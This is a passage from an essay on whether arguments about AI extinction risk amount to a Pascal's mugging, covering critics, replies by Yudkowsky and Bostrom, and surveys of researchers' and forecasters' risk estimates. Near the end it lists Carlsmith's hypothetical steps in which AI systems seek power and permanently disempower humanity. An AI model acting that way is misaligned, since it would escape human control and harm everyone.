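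As in Karnofsky's case, the people Matthews was criticising supplied the tiny probability themselves, and it was the probability of *reducing* the risk. His reply doesn't apply to someone who thinks AI safety deserves some money because the danger is likely and the work has a fair chance of helping.

Matthews also objected that nobody knows the probability. He wrote that giving $1,000 to MIRI might cut the odds of extinction by 10^-17, or only by 10^-66. With 10^52 future lives at stake, the first figure gives an expected 10^35 lives saved and the second gives less than a trillionth of a life. The donation saves one expected life if it cuts the odds by 10^-52, so a donor would need to know whether the true figure is above or below that. Matthews thought that the available numbers were made up and that nobody could know this.

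The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander answered in *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) that people can rule out Matthews's smaller number for the chance that a $1,000 donation averts a catastrophe, because "nothing is ever 10^-66". He imagined a researcher about to switch on an unfriendly superintelligence when a tornado sucks the researcher into the air, a meteorite knocks the researcher onto a rooftop, and terrorists blow up the building. A newspaper then lands on the body, reporting that Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have tied in the presidential election and that the researcher has won the lottery for the second time in a row. Alexander multiplied rough probabilities for these events and got 10^-65, so anyone who accepts Matthews's smaller number must think this story ten times as likely as the donation averting a catastrophe.

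Alexander argues that a made-up number can still be a bad estimate. Matthews thought the donation was unlikely to work and gave it a tiny probability without asking whether he believed it was that small. The same criticism applies to anyone who calls AI risk a mugging and picks a probability to fit that description.

His argument has limits. Matthews was writing about how much a donation reduces the odds of a catastrophe. That reduction is the difference between two probabilities, and it can be much smaller than either of them. If a donation has a one in a billion chance of averting a catastrophe and nearly the same chance of causing one, it reduces the odds by almost nothing. It would take an extraordinary coincidence for the two chances to match to 65 decimal places, but the chance of causing a catastrophe could easily be the larger one, as Karnofsky feared, and then the donation would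 do harm.

Alexander also ruled out only the lower of Matthews's two numbers. The higher, 10^-17, is still a hundred billion times smaller than Lewis's threshold of one in a million, so someone who gives money because of a chance that small is doing what Bostrom's Pascal did. Alexander agreed that this kind of argument is philosophically shaky, and said that people who worry about AI neither depend on it nor use it very often. But he defended it, arguing that it fails only when the numbers are very strange.

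Ryan Carey replied differently in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*. Matthews had given four brief reasons for doubt: AI might not be possible, intelligence might not be enough to dominate humans, AI might be a tool instead of an agent, and nobody knows how to define friendliness. Carey argued that none of these would lower the chance of doing useful safety research below one in a hundred. He did not object if Matthews only meant that it was awkward for people to keep using Pascal's mugging arguments. A commenter who had also attended the conference confirmed that people there used such arguments, but thought Carey had been unfair because Matthews's real complaint was that any minute probability was as well supported as any other.

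That complaint doesn't depend on the probability being tiny. In *Beware Pascal's Scams*, Nick Szabo warns against movements that ask people to hope for or worry about very improbable outcomes with huge consequences, and he traces the problem to general uncertainty. His example is a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning $1 billion, which is worth $1 million to someone who doesn't mind risk. Those odds are far from absurd, but if the true chance could just as well be 1 in 10 million, the gamble may be worth only $100, and someone who has spent a year's salary on it has made a bad mistake.

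In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) writes of his earlier view of AI, "Eleven years onward, it is extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong." He now works for the funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, which supports work on AI risk. In 2015 he had assumed that mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would be preparing for AI if it were such a big deal, and he had distrusted anything that sounded like futurism. Both were reasons to think that powerful AI was unlikely, and they had little to do with Pascal's mugging.

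He doesn't mention the wizard in the 2026 piece, and he doesn't need to take it back, because the people who told him that an infinitesimal chance was enough were using a bad argument even if they were right about AI. He singles out three people from the conference, Chris Olah, Amanda Askell and Buck Shlegeris, who all went on to influential careers in the field. This is some evidence that one person can affect how AI develops, but he picked them because they succeeded, and an influential career doesn't necessarily lower the risk of extinction.

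### Evans and the motives of the worried

The writer Dylan Evans made the charge more aggressively in *The Great AI Swindle* (2015), which accuses people who worry about unfriendly AI of falling for a Pascal's mugging. He says they tend to argue that even a very low probability of being wiped out by machines justifies putting some brainpower into prevention. He then conflates two probabilities when he writes of "a small chance of unfriendly AI, or a small chance of preventing it". He adds that the sums come out right if you invent billions of future people who exist only in software.

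Evans doesn't quote anyone who argues this way, and he gives neither a figure for the risk nor a reason to think it is low. He says that other dangers this century are "more pressing and more probable", but this only compares the risks. It could be true even if AI had a 10 percent chance of killing everyone.

Most of his case is about motive. He thinks the argument appeals to narcissists who would like to save the world and brings in money from rich donors. If he is right, readers should put less trust in what its proponents say about the size of the risk. But their motives are no reason to think the risk is small, because people can profit from warning about a real danger, as sellers of flood insurance do.

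The only outside judgment Evans cites is GiveWell's refusal to endorse any of the organisations concerned. Karnofsky had explained the refusal in the Singularity Institute's case, and his reasons were about its plans and competence. He had also called existential risk a promising cause for donors. GiveWell's refusal is therefore a good reason to be careful about where to donate, but it is weak evidence that AI is safe.

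### Leben's wager

Derek Leben's 2020 article in Philosophy Now compares AI risk to Pascal's wager without making the charge. Leben thinks there is a very good case that the probability of disaster is "significantly high", because a superpowerful AI's values would probably conflict with human ones. He adds a "plausibility threshold", a probability that a danger must exceed before anyone should count it. He contrasts AI risk with the German chemist Otto Rössler's fear that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole and destroy the Earth. Physicists thought this extremely unlikely, though none declared it utterly impossible. Leben suggests it may fall below the threshold, but he doesn't say where the threshold is.

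Leben's objection comes later and resembles the many-gods reply to Pascal. He argues that humanity might need superintelligent AI to survive some other threat, so not building it could also lead to extinction. He treats both extinctions as infinite losses, says they cancel out, and concludes that people should build AI for its ordinary benefits, such as an end to poverty and disease.

The two losses cancel only because they are infinite. An infinite loss multiplied by 10 percent is the same size as one multiplied by 1 percent, so Leben can ignore which extinction is more likely. He couldn't ignore this if the losses were finite. Suppose that building AI carries a 10 percent risk of killing the 8 billion people now alive and that not building it carries a 1 percent risk. Building it would then cause an expected 720 million more deaths, which the benefits would have to outweigh. If the two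 percentages were swapped, the same calculation would favor building it. Leben gives no figure for either risk, so his argument can't show that building AI is the better choice. A third option is to build it later, once people know more about how to do so safely.

### More recent uses

In 2026, Doctorow compared Bengio's warning to Pascal's wager and gave a reason to doubt the warning. He thinks current techniques won't lead to intelligence. If he is right, the particular danger that worries Bengio is remote, at least until someone finds a different technique. This argument concerns the baseline probability of the danger, and readers can check it against what AI systems do.

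Other recent versions of the charge grant that the baseline risk is high. One is Thornley's coin-flipping God, also from 2026, although Thornley goes on to reject the charge. A participant on the Effective Altruism Forum endorses it, estimating that almost no one who works on AI safety reduces the risk by more than about 50 in a million, or 1 in 20,000. The participant wouldn't devote a life to a religion at those odds, even for infinite bliss, and so regards a career in AI safety as Pascalian too.

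Another participant objected that nobody would call a lottery Pascalian if it had a 1 in 20,000 chance of winning and paid out more on average than a ticket cost. The participant added that people also vote, fight in wars and campaign for nuclear policies that are unlikely to pass. The first participant replied that whether something is Pascalian depends on how much a person gives up, so devoting a whole career to nuclear policy is Pascalian, but voting isn't because it takes little time.

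That is a reasonable worry about putting everything on one bet, but it differs from the worry about the mugger. Bostrom's Pascal loses only a wallet, and his mistake would be the same if he lost a penny. A chance of 1 in 20,000 is also 50 times Lewis's threshold. In the thread *Is voting a Pascal's mugging?*, someone asks whether searching for a breakthrough in cancer treatment is one too. One answer is that a researcher at a leading company or institution has a decent chance of making a breakthrough, so the comparison with the mugger fails there as well.

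Another contributor to the Forum suggests that some critics who call AI risk a Pascal's mugging may object to changing laws on the basis of somebody's subjective beliefs, without an empirical track record, rather than to acting on small probabilities. Matthews's complaint about made-up numbers was similar, and so was Gold's.

### How the critics divide

Five of these critics make the charge against AI risk or against efforts to reduce it: Karnofsky, Matthews, Evans, Doctorow and the Forum participant who gave the 1 in 20,000 estimate. They fall into the three groups described earlier, depending on where the low probability comes from.

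- Karnofsky and Matthews attack an argument that already concedes a minute probability. Neither begs the question.
- Doctorow and the Forum participant argue for a low probability on separate grounds. Doctorow's grounds are about the technology, and the participant's are about how little one person can do.
- Evans asserts that the probability is low and gives no argument for it. He comes closest to using the label as a substitute for a reason.

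None of the five gives a figure for the baseline probability or an argument that would bring it anywhere near one in a million. Even Doctorow would need to be almost certain about the limits of current techniques, and about whatever comes after them, to justify a probability that low.

This sample is small and hand-picked, so it can't show how common each version is. It includes only people who wrote the charge down and said something about why. People who make the charge in passing may well give fewer reasons, and the circular version needs none, so it could be much more common in conversation than one in five.

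## What Yudkowsky, Bostrom and others have said about tiny probabilities

Karnofsky and Matthews made the charge of Pascal's mugging against people who argued from a tiny chance of success. The best-known advocates may not argue that way. When Karnofsky repeated in 2013 that many LessWrong readers accepted such arguments, Yudkowsky asked him who they were and wrote, "I invented that term to illustrate something that I thought was a fallacy."

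### Why Yudkowsky rejects the argument

Yudkowsky told Karnofsky that people who work on existential risk should not argue from low probabilities of large impacts, because some efforts have at least a medium chance of reducing the risk, and money spent on unlikely ones is not available for those. Suppose that one project has a 1 percent chance of averting extinction and another, at the same cost, has a one in a billion chance. The first is ten million times better whether the future holds 8 billion lives or 10^52, because both projects would save the same number of lives if they succeeded. This comparison only applies if a project with a 1 percent chance exists and the donor is free to choose it. Yudkowsky admitted that people who fund asteroid defence can't always be persuaded to fund AI research instead.

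He also thought it was bad reasoning to argue that a risk matters however tiny its probability, because this makes a person insensitive to the facts. If 10^52 lives are at stake, a 10 percent risk has an expected loss of 10^51 lives. If new evidence cuts the risk to one in a trillion, the expected loss is still 10^40 lives, which outweighs any ordinary concern. Someone who argues from the stakes alone therefore has no reason to look at the evidence.

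In *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse*, Yudkowsky writes that he does "abjure, refute, and disclaim" all multiplying of tiny probabilities by large impacts for existential risk. He thinks people who organise their lives around a 1 in 10,000 chance of something huge will almost certainly fail. A commenter who appears to be Yudkowsky writes under the post that he is usually fine with ignoring a one-time probability of 0.1 percent, and that he would be uncomfortable building his life around even a 10 percent chance. Lewis sets a much lower threshold. He thinks the worry about mugging shouldn't come up until the probability is below one in a million.

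But Yudkowsky still thinks the stakes are vast. In the same LessWrong thread, he called 7 billion lives a "stupidly low number" to use for extinction, because he thinks the value of future galaxies makes existential risk more important than every other cause. In one sentence of *Being Half-Rational*, he seems to go further and say that even a tiny reduction in existential risk outranks any project that doesn't help to bring about a happy intergalactic civilization. If so, he avoids the mugger's logic mainly because he expects better chances to be available. His disavowal would be less reassuring to someone who doubts that.

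A critic in the thread offered an example of the kind of argument that Yudkowsky said he opposed. It was a talk in support of the Singularity Institute, which the critic believed had relied on a probability of 1 in 2,000. Yudkowsky promised to disown the talk if it offered no better chance than that, and then looked through it. The speaker had multiplied four guesses:

- an 80 percent chance that somebody eventually builds advanced AI
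- an 80 percent chance that such an AI kills everyone if it has no safeguards
- a 40 percent chance that people manage to build the safeguards
- a 30 percent chance that they manage it because of current work.

The product is just under 8 percent. Yudkowsky found some of the guesses suspiciously middling, but said that sane people start internet companies on chances of about this size. The figure of 1 in 2,000 had come from an online discussion of the talk, so at least some people interested in the Institute were reasoning from lower numbers. The critic also objected to the last guess, which had to be the chance that everyone would die if nobody funded the Institute and survive if somebody did. The critic thought this chance should be very low for an organisation that hadn't shown it was impressive at anything else.

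### Fermi's 10 percent

*Being Half-Rational* also contains a warning for people who make the charge. Yudkowsky quotes a story about Leo Szilard, the first physicist to see that a nuclear chain reaction might be possible. Szilard wanted Enrico Fermi to take the idea seriously, but Fermi answered "Nuts!" When Szilard and another physicist, Isidor Rabi, asked him why, Fermi said there was only a "remote possibility" of a chain reaction. Rabi asked what that meant, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is not remote "if it means that we may die of it".

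Yudkowsky thinks Fermi's real mistake was to give a probability as low as ten percent, so he doesn't read the exchange with Rabi as a success for multiplying a low probability by a high stake. Nobody had demonstrated a chain reaction, but nobody would have expected a demonstration by then even if chain reactions were possible, and nothing in known physics made them unlikely. Yudkowsky suspects that if Fermi had foreseen Rabi's reply, he would have said one percent, or one in ten thousand, or whatever number let him dismiss the possibility. This is a guess about Fermi's psychology, and Yudkowsky concedes that it may be unkind to a famously good estimator.

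On this view, people can make two mistakes that partly cancel. The first is using clever arguments to shrink a probability, for example by listing everything that would have to happen and leaving out the alternative routes, or by putting Szilard in the class of people who think the fate of the world depends on them. The second is multiplying the shrunken probability by an enormous stake, which leads them to act anyway. A person who stops multiplying but still shrinks probabilities is half-rational and will ignore real dangers. Fermi could have argued his estimate down to one in ten thousand and then reasonably said that nobody should worry about chances that small.

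A critic who refuses to pay the mugger should check how they arrived at a tiny probability for AI. Yudkowsky tests any rule about high-stakes claims by asking whether it would doom the planet if the planet really were in danger. Refusing to act on a one in a billion chance passes that test fairly well, because dangers that unlikely hardly ever turn out to be real. Assuming that every claim of great danger has a one in a billion chance fails it, because people would then ignore a real danger too.

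One historical case can't show how often it is right to take such claims at face value, since Szilard is famous because he was right. Yudkowsky answers that Szilard and Rabi saw the logic in advance, not just in hindsight. They did, but they also had a physical mechanism that could be tested by counting neutrons. Nobody has as clean a test for whether a future AI will kill everyone. Yudkowsky's other example is molecular nanotechnology, which he expected to work but described as an open question, so it couldn't yet count as a success for his method.

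More than a decade later, Yudkowsky told the story again with Nate Soares in *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They write that the story doesn't show that every remote possibility of death is worth worrying about. Ten percent isn't remote, and they add that a sufficiently remote possibility "would simply not be worth thinking about". So Yudkowsky's position on small probabilities of disaster has stayed the same.

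In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote a post treating humanity's survival as very unlikely. A commenter on LessWrong replied that people had been right to reject the comparison with Pascal's mugging while the argument was about a substantial risk, but that the comparison fits if the chance of *averting* the catastrophe is tiny. The commenter put the threshold for projects like AI safety at around 1 in 1,000, and offered to withdraw the objection if Yudkowsky thought the chance of success was still over 1 percent.

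The commenter has a point, because the chance that an action averts a catastrophe can't exceed the chance that humanity survives if someone takes it. If humanity has a 1 in 10,000 chance of surviving even with everyone's best efforts, those efforts have at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the difference, although the baseline risk is close to 100 percent. Yudkowsky's own rule in *Being Half-Rational* is that work on AI would be a Pascal's wager if the whole route to a good outcome had a tiny probability and someone used the large payoff to shut down further discussion. The rule concerns that whole probability, not the small share of it that one extra dollar buys. Whether he now breaks this rule depends on how likely he thinks any route is to work, including the global ban on advanced AI that he and Soares propose.

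### Bostrom's calculation

Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) is a better target for critics, but it starts with large probabilities. Bostrom writes that estimates of 10 to 20 percent for existential risk this century are "fairly typical" among people who have examined the question, though they rely heavily on subjective judgment. These estimates cover all sources of risk, not just AI. In a note, he cites an informal poll of experts on global catastrophes, whose median answer was a 19 percent chance of human extinction by 2100. He also cites the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 report on the economics of climate change. To set a discount rate, it assumed an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year, which comes to 9.5 percent over a century.

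He then writes that perhaps the strongest reason for judging the total risk to be significant is how much is at stake, and that even a small probability of catastrophe "could be highly practically significant". The more natural reading is that a small risk can still matter a great deal, which is true of small risks in general and is different from saying that this risk is small. If "significant" instead meant "probable", he would be inferring a high probability from the high stakes, the opposite of the inference Yudkowsky found in sceptics of cryonics, who went from a huge payoff to a low probability.

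The famous numbers come a few paragraphs later. Bostrom first considers only people living on Earth. If the planet can support a billion people for another billion years, and each person lives for about a century, there could be 10^16 future lives. He then considers minds that run on computers spread across the reachable universe, which gives 10^54 years of experience, or 10^52 lives of ordinary length. He gives this second figure a mere 1 percent chance of being correct and supposes that someone reduces existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point". That is 10^-9 × 10^-9 × 10^-2, or 10^-20. The expected number of lives saved is then:

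10^52 × 10^-2 × 10^-20 = 10^30

Bostrom writes that the reduction is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives". That is 10^20 lives (10^11 × 10^9), ten billion times fewer than his own inputs imply. His *Existential Risks FAQ* (2013) gives the same answer. For people on Earth, the FAQ's answer differs from the paper's, apparently because the FAQ treats a millionth of a percentage point as a millionth.

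| | Earth only | Minds across space |
|---|---|---|
| Future lives | 10^16 | 10^52 |
| Chance that the figure is right | taken as given | 1 percent |
| Reduction in existential risk | 10^-8 | 10^-20 |
| Expected lives saved | 10^8 | 10^30 |
| Answer printed in the paper | 10^8 | 10^20 |
| Answer printed in the FAQ | 10^10 | 10^20 |

The slip makes Bostrom's claim weaker than it could have been, but his conclusion holds either way, since 10^20 lives are still far more than a billion. It is a little worrying, though, that an error by a factor of ten billion makes no difference. In most calculations, an error that large would change the decision, and someone would recheck the inputs.

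The tiny number in this calculation is the amount by which somebody *reduces* the risk. Bostrom discusses the risk itself in terms of 10 to 20 percent, so a critic who cites the calculation to show that he thinks extinction is extremely unlikely has misread him.

The calculation does look like a mugging in other ways. The reduction of 10^-20 is ten thousand times smaller than the probability that Pascal, in Bostrom's 2009 dialogue, assigns to the mugger keeping his promise. The argument also fails without the people who might live in the future, because a reduction of 10^-20 saves an expected total of less than a billionth of one life among the 8 billion people now alive. In the Earth-only version, a reduction of 10^-8 saves an expected 80 people now alive. That is worth having, but it is far less than the hundred million lives Bostrom gets by counting future generations.

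Yudkowsky might not call even the larger calculation a Pascal's mugging. He has complained that people now use the term for any high-stakes request that makes them *feel* mugged, and has said this makes him regret inventing it. The problem that interested him needs far bigger numbers, like 3^^^^3. The observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, and he thinks ordinary claims about a universe of that size shouldn't cause the same difficulty. He may be right that 10^52 doesn't break probability theory, but a person who gives up saving a billion lives for a 10^-20 chance still has to defend the choice.

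Bostrom doesn't quite recommend that choice, writing only that "one might consequently argue" that the tiniest reduction in existential risk is worth more than any ordinary good, such as saving a billion lives. In note 10 to the same passage, he warns of important unresolved issues about infinite values and "extremely small chances", and cites his own paper on Pascal's mugging. He also calls his practical advice to maximise the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe a rule of thumb, not a principle of absolute validity. So he knew about the objection and set it aside. His FAQ for a wider audience repeats the calculation without the warning in note 10.

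The FAQ also applies the idea to asteroid mapping. Bostrom says that more money for mapping large asteroids would probably reduce existential risk by a tiny amount, because asteroids are only a small danger on a timescale of a century. He thinks this might still do more expected good than conventional charity, though he says this isn't obvious because conventional charity may also affect existential risk. But he expects research on existential risk to be more cost-effective than asteroid mapping, which is close to Yudkowsky's point that better options exist.

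### The New Yorker's version

Many people learned of the argument from *The Doomsday Invention* (Khatchadourian, 2015), a New Yorker profile of Bostrom that left out most of these qualifications. It presents Bostrom as arguing that extinction is near-infinitely bad "no matter how improbable" it may be, so even the tiniest step toward preventing it is near-infinitely valuable. It then gives the calculation with the 1 percent chance and the billionth of a billionth.

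The calculation closely follows the 2013 paper, but the sentence before it does not. Bostrom's figures in the paper are enormous but finite, and he claims that a *small* probability of catastrophe could matter, not that any probability would be enough. The tiny number in the paper is the reduction in extinction risk. Treating it as the probability of extinction makes him sound much more like someone who would pay the mugger.

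Rob Wiblin, of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that he had asked Bostrom about the passage in the profile, and that Bostrom said he had never put the argument to the journalist that way. Another participant replied that the journalist had taken it straight from Bostrom's paper, and that a couple of people remembered Bostrom making a similar argument at an Effective Altruism Global conference. Both accounts could be true, since Bostrom could have published the calculation and still objected to the sentence that introduces it. Wiblin's report is second-hand and covers only how Bostrom put the argument, not whether he accepts it.

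Bostrom seems not to have published an outright rejection of the argument. The nearest thing is someone else's description of his work, quoted in the Forum thread *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*. Fanaticism is the view that a chance of a large enough good, however tiny the chance, is better than a modest good that is certain. According to the quoted passage, Bostrom reduced this view to absurdity for choices about one's own interests in a 2009 dialogue, and in a 2011 paper he counted it against a moral theory if it leads to a weak form of fanaticism. If this description is accurate, Bostrom has treated the principle behind his own calculation as a serious problem, though he may still be unsure how to solve it, as note 10 suggests.

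### Bostrom without the far future

Bostrom's more recent work on AI uses much larger probabilities. In Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he asks when people should launch an AI far more capable than humans, if they care only about those who are already alive. The first model compares launching immediately with never launching. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average without such an AI. With it, medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give them about 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everybody, launching increases life expectancy when:

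(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds as long as x is below about 97 percent. If the AI would extend life to only 60 years, the limit falls to 33 percent.

Bostrom then lets people wait while safety research lowers the risk. His tables start with risks of 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 and 99 percent. In a later model, nobody knows which of the seven is correct and each is equally likely, so the average risk is 50 percent. Bostrom chose these values to cover a wide range and calls some of them perhaps unrealistically extreme, so they aren't a forecast. Even so, the lowest is a hundred thousand times higher than one in 10 million.

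The advice depends heavily on which of these probabilities is right. If research removes 10 percent of the remaining risk each year and people value all future years equally, the best time to launch in the model is immediately when the risk is 5 percent, after about eight months when it is 20 percent, and after more than nine years when it is 50 percent. The argument is therefore sensitive to the state of reality, as Yudkowsky wanted. The paper doesn't settle when to launch, and Bostrom says in a note at the top of the version he posted online that it leaves out other important factors, including future generations. He points out that his earlier work, which counted them, could justify very long delays. So counting the far future can change the advice a lot even when none of the probabilities is tiny.

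The paper angered Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who has long warned about AI. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the case for accelerating AI "abhorrent". He is 58, and writes about his chances of reaching 65 rather than dying in an AI catastrophe first. This worry about his own life doesn't depend on Bostrom's larger numbers.

### A low bar for taking risks seriously

Some people argue that even quite unlikely disasters deserve attention, without claiming that an AI disaster is unlikely. In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price defends the rule that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was answering an editorial in the journal *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price suggests that rate as a very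 crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species.

Price anticipates the objection that, if tiny probabilities matter, somebody could block almost any activity by claiming it might cause a big enough disaster. He calls this a reasonable point, and says that any practical response has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. But he doesn't think the objection is relevant to AI at present, because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny".

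His threshold of 1 in 10 million is below Lewis's, so the rule could apply to risks that some people would call Pascalian. The rule doesn't depend on a vast future, though. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 expected deaths, which is more than enough to justify some precautions. The harder problem is deciding whom to believe. Price names Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher at Berkeley, as one of the people raising the alarm, and a mugger has no comparable standing. Price acknowledges that other researchers with relevant expertise dismiss the danger, but he replies that they have to meet a higher standard of proof, because wrongly ignoring an extinction risk is much worse than wrongly worrying about one. That is a good reason to investigate the risk, but it isn't evidence of how large the risk is.

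In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Lewis says he has heard people who worry about AI put the risk at only 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 and conclude that they must be falling for Pascal's wager by working on it. He thinks this is a mistake. If the risk is a hundred times lower, the work is a hundred times less promising, other things being equal, and a person's time may be better spent on something else. But that is an ordinary comparison between two uses of time. He would call a chance Pascalian only if it were more like 1 in 10 billion.

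### People who accept tiny probabilities

The charge does fit some people who defend the reasoning. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, who complained about readers calling the argument about insects a Pascal's mugging, has also written that the expected value of reducing existential risk is extremely massive "if not infinite", and thinks it is clearly infinite. For readers who don't accept that, the blogger assumes a 0.01 percent chance that Bostrom's figure of 10^52 happy people is right.

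That chance leaves an expected 10^48 future lives, so an action that reduces the risk of extinction by 10^-48 is worth one expected life. Almost anything a person does, including handing a wallet to a stranger, might raise or lower the risk by more than that. If the expected value really is infinite, the arithmetic is even less useful as a guide, for the same reason that it was no use in Pascal's original wager.

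Chappell makes a more cautious version of the argument in reply to a sceptic who found only inconclusive evidence that humanity faces a brief period of high risk followed by a long, safe future. He says that even a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation. To rule this out, a sceptic would have to show that the most favorable scenario is vanishingly unlikely. The small probability here is the chance that the future is enormous, and 1 percent is not especially small. The argument becomes Pascalian only if it also relies on a minute chance of making a difference.

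A few philosophers defend fanaticism. Hayden Wilkinson published a long defence of it in 2022. Another defender, who answered the question *If you accept Fanaticism, how do you respond to Pascal's wager*, would accept the wager when the payoff is moral, but is less sure about purely selfish choices, where there may be a limit to how much any reward is worth to one person. Someone who accepts fanaticism can't dismiss the mugger because the probability is too small, but can still argue that another use of the money has a better chance of producing something just as valuable.

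In the Forum discussion of the New Yorker profile, one participant described the argument that even a tiny chance of success justifies AI safety work as a fallback for people who think the work almost certainly won't succeed. That participant thought it would be better to argue that the work has a decent chance, but understood the temptation to use the fallback. Another said that arguments in Bostrom's style made up most of what they heard in favor of reducing existential risk. Matthews left his weekend at Google with much the same impression. An advocate who believes the risk is 10 percent can easily give that impression by adding that the work would be worth doing even if the chance of success were one in a quadrillion, because critics will remember that part.

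## How likely researchers and forecasters think an AI catastrophe is

Hubinger puts the chance that AI kills everyone at over 10 percent, and Irving puts it at about 50 percent. Both work on AI safety, so a critic may want estimates from other people too. Several organisations have collected estimates from wider groups, including AI researchers with other specialties and forecasters with good records on ordinary questions.

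These surveys usually ask how likely a catastrophe is, not how likely it would be if nobody did anything more to prevent it, which is the baseline probability. People who expect governments and companies to act in time will give lower answers to the first question. If those efforts help, the baseline is somewhat higher than most of the answers below.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

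The newest figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in 2025 to question the same people about AI repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of 339 experts. The Institute also questions members of the public and superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting events such as elections and wars.

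In May and June 2026, the Institute asked about a catastrophe that kills more than 10 percent of humanity within five years. That is over 800 million deaths, though still far short of extinction. The panelists said how likely AI was to cause such a catastrophe under different assumptions about its progress up to 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is still only an assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or beats the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median expert's answers:

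| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

An overall figure depends on how likely each scenario is. Leaving aside a middle scenario, a panelist who gave rapid progress a 25 percent chance and slow progress 75 percent would get an overall figure of 4 percent by 2100 (0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2). A commenter under *Introducing LEAP* pointed out that the Institute had asked panelists which scenario would best match reality but published their answers as plain probabilities of each scenario. The Institute agreed to correct this.

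The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 57.5 percent of the panel's experts and 69.8 percent of its superforecasters expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 42 percent of the public. A person can, without contradiction, expect AI to do a lot of good and still see a few percent chance that it kills hundreds of millions of people.

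### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts ran the best-known survey of AI researchers in 2023 and published it in 2024. It questioned 2,778 researchers and varied the wording. One version, which set no time limit, asked how likely future advances in AI were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered this version, with a median of 5 percent and a mean of 16.2 percent. The middle 90 percent of the answers ran from 0 to 70 percent. The mean is higher than the median because a minority gave very high numbers.

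Another version, about the next hundred years, got a mean of 14.4 percent, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised how AI Impacts framed its questions. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that it tried four wordings, and that the median was 5 percent for three of them and 10 percent for the other. So small changes of wording didn't matter much in this survey, at least among the people who chose to answer it.

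More recent surveys have asked researchers about their attitudes. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a survey in which more than half favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, asked more than 4,000 researchers what worried them most about AI. The team concludes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation) that extinction is not the top worry for most of them. This is useful evidence about what researchers think the public should be discussing, but it doesn't contradict the 5 percent median, because somebody who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction and a 90 percent chance of mass misinformation may well name misinformation.

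### Earlier estimates

The Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to Rose Hadshar and the Institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts made forecasts, debated them and revised them. The median probability they gave for an AI catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of humanity by 2100 was 2.13 percent among superforecasters and 12 percent among AI specialists. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 0.38 percent and 3 percent.

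The Forecasting Research Institute later brought 22 people from the two camps together to find out why they disagreed. The median pair's forecasts of an existential catastrophe from AI were 22.7 percentage points apart. The participants then looked for questions about events before 2030 whose answers would bring their forecasts closer. According to the Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, one of the best questions they found would close the gap by only about 1.2 points. So both sides may hold roughly their present views in 2030, even if they agree about everything that has happened by then.

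Two individual estimates have also been influential. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord gave a 1 in 10 chance that AI with the wrong goals causes an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, split the danger into six steps and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had happened. By 2070:

- people can build AI systems that plan and act strategically, and can afford to: 65 percent
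- they have strong incentives to do so: 80 percent
- safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive: 40 percent
- some of the unsafe systems seek power in ways that do great damage: 65 percent
- this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power: 40 percent
- that loss is an existential catastrophe: 95 percent.

Multiplying Carlsmith's probabilities for the six steps gives about 5 percent. He called this figure "highly-unstable", and in May 2022, about a year after publishing it, he raised it to over 10 percent. That change would be big for an insurer, but it is very small compared with the gap between 5 percent and the probabilities in a Pascal's mugging. To get a product of one in a million, he would have had to give the six steps an average probability of about 10 percent.

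### Figures from well-known people

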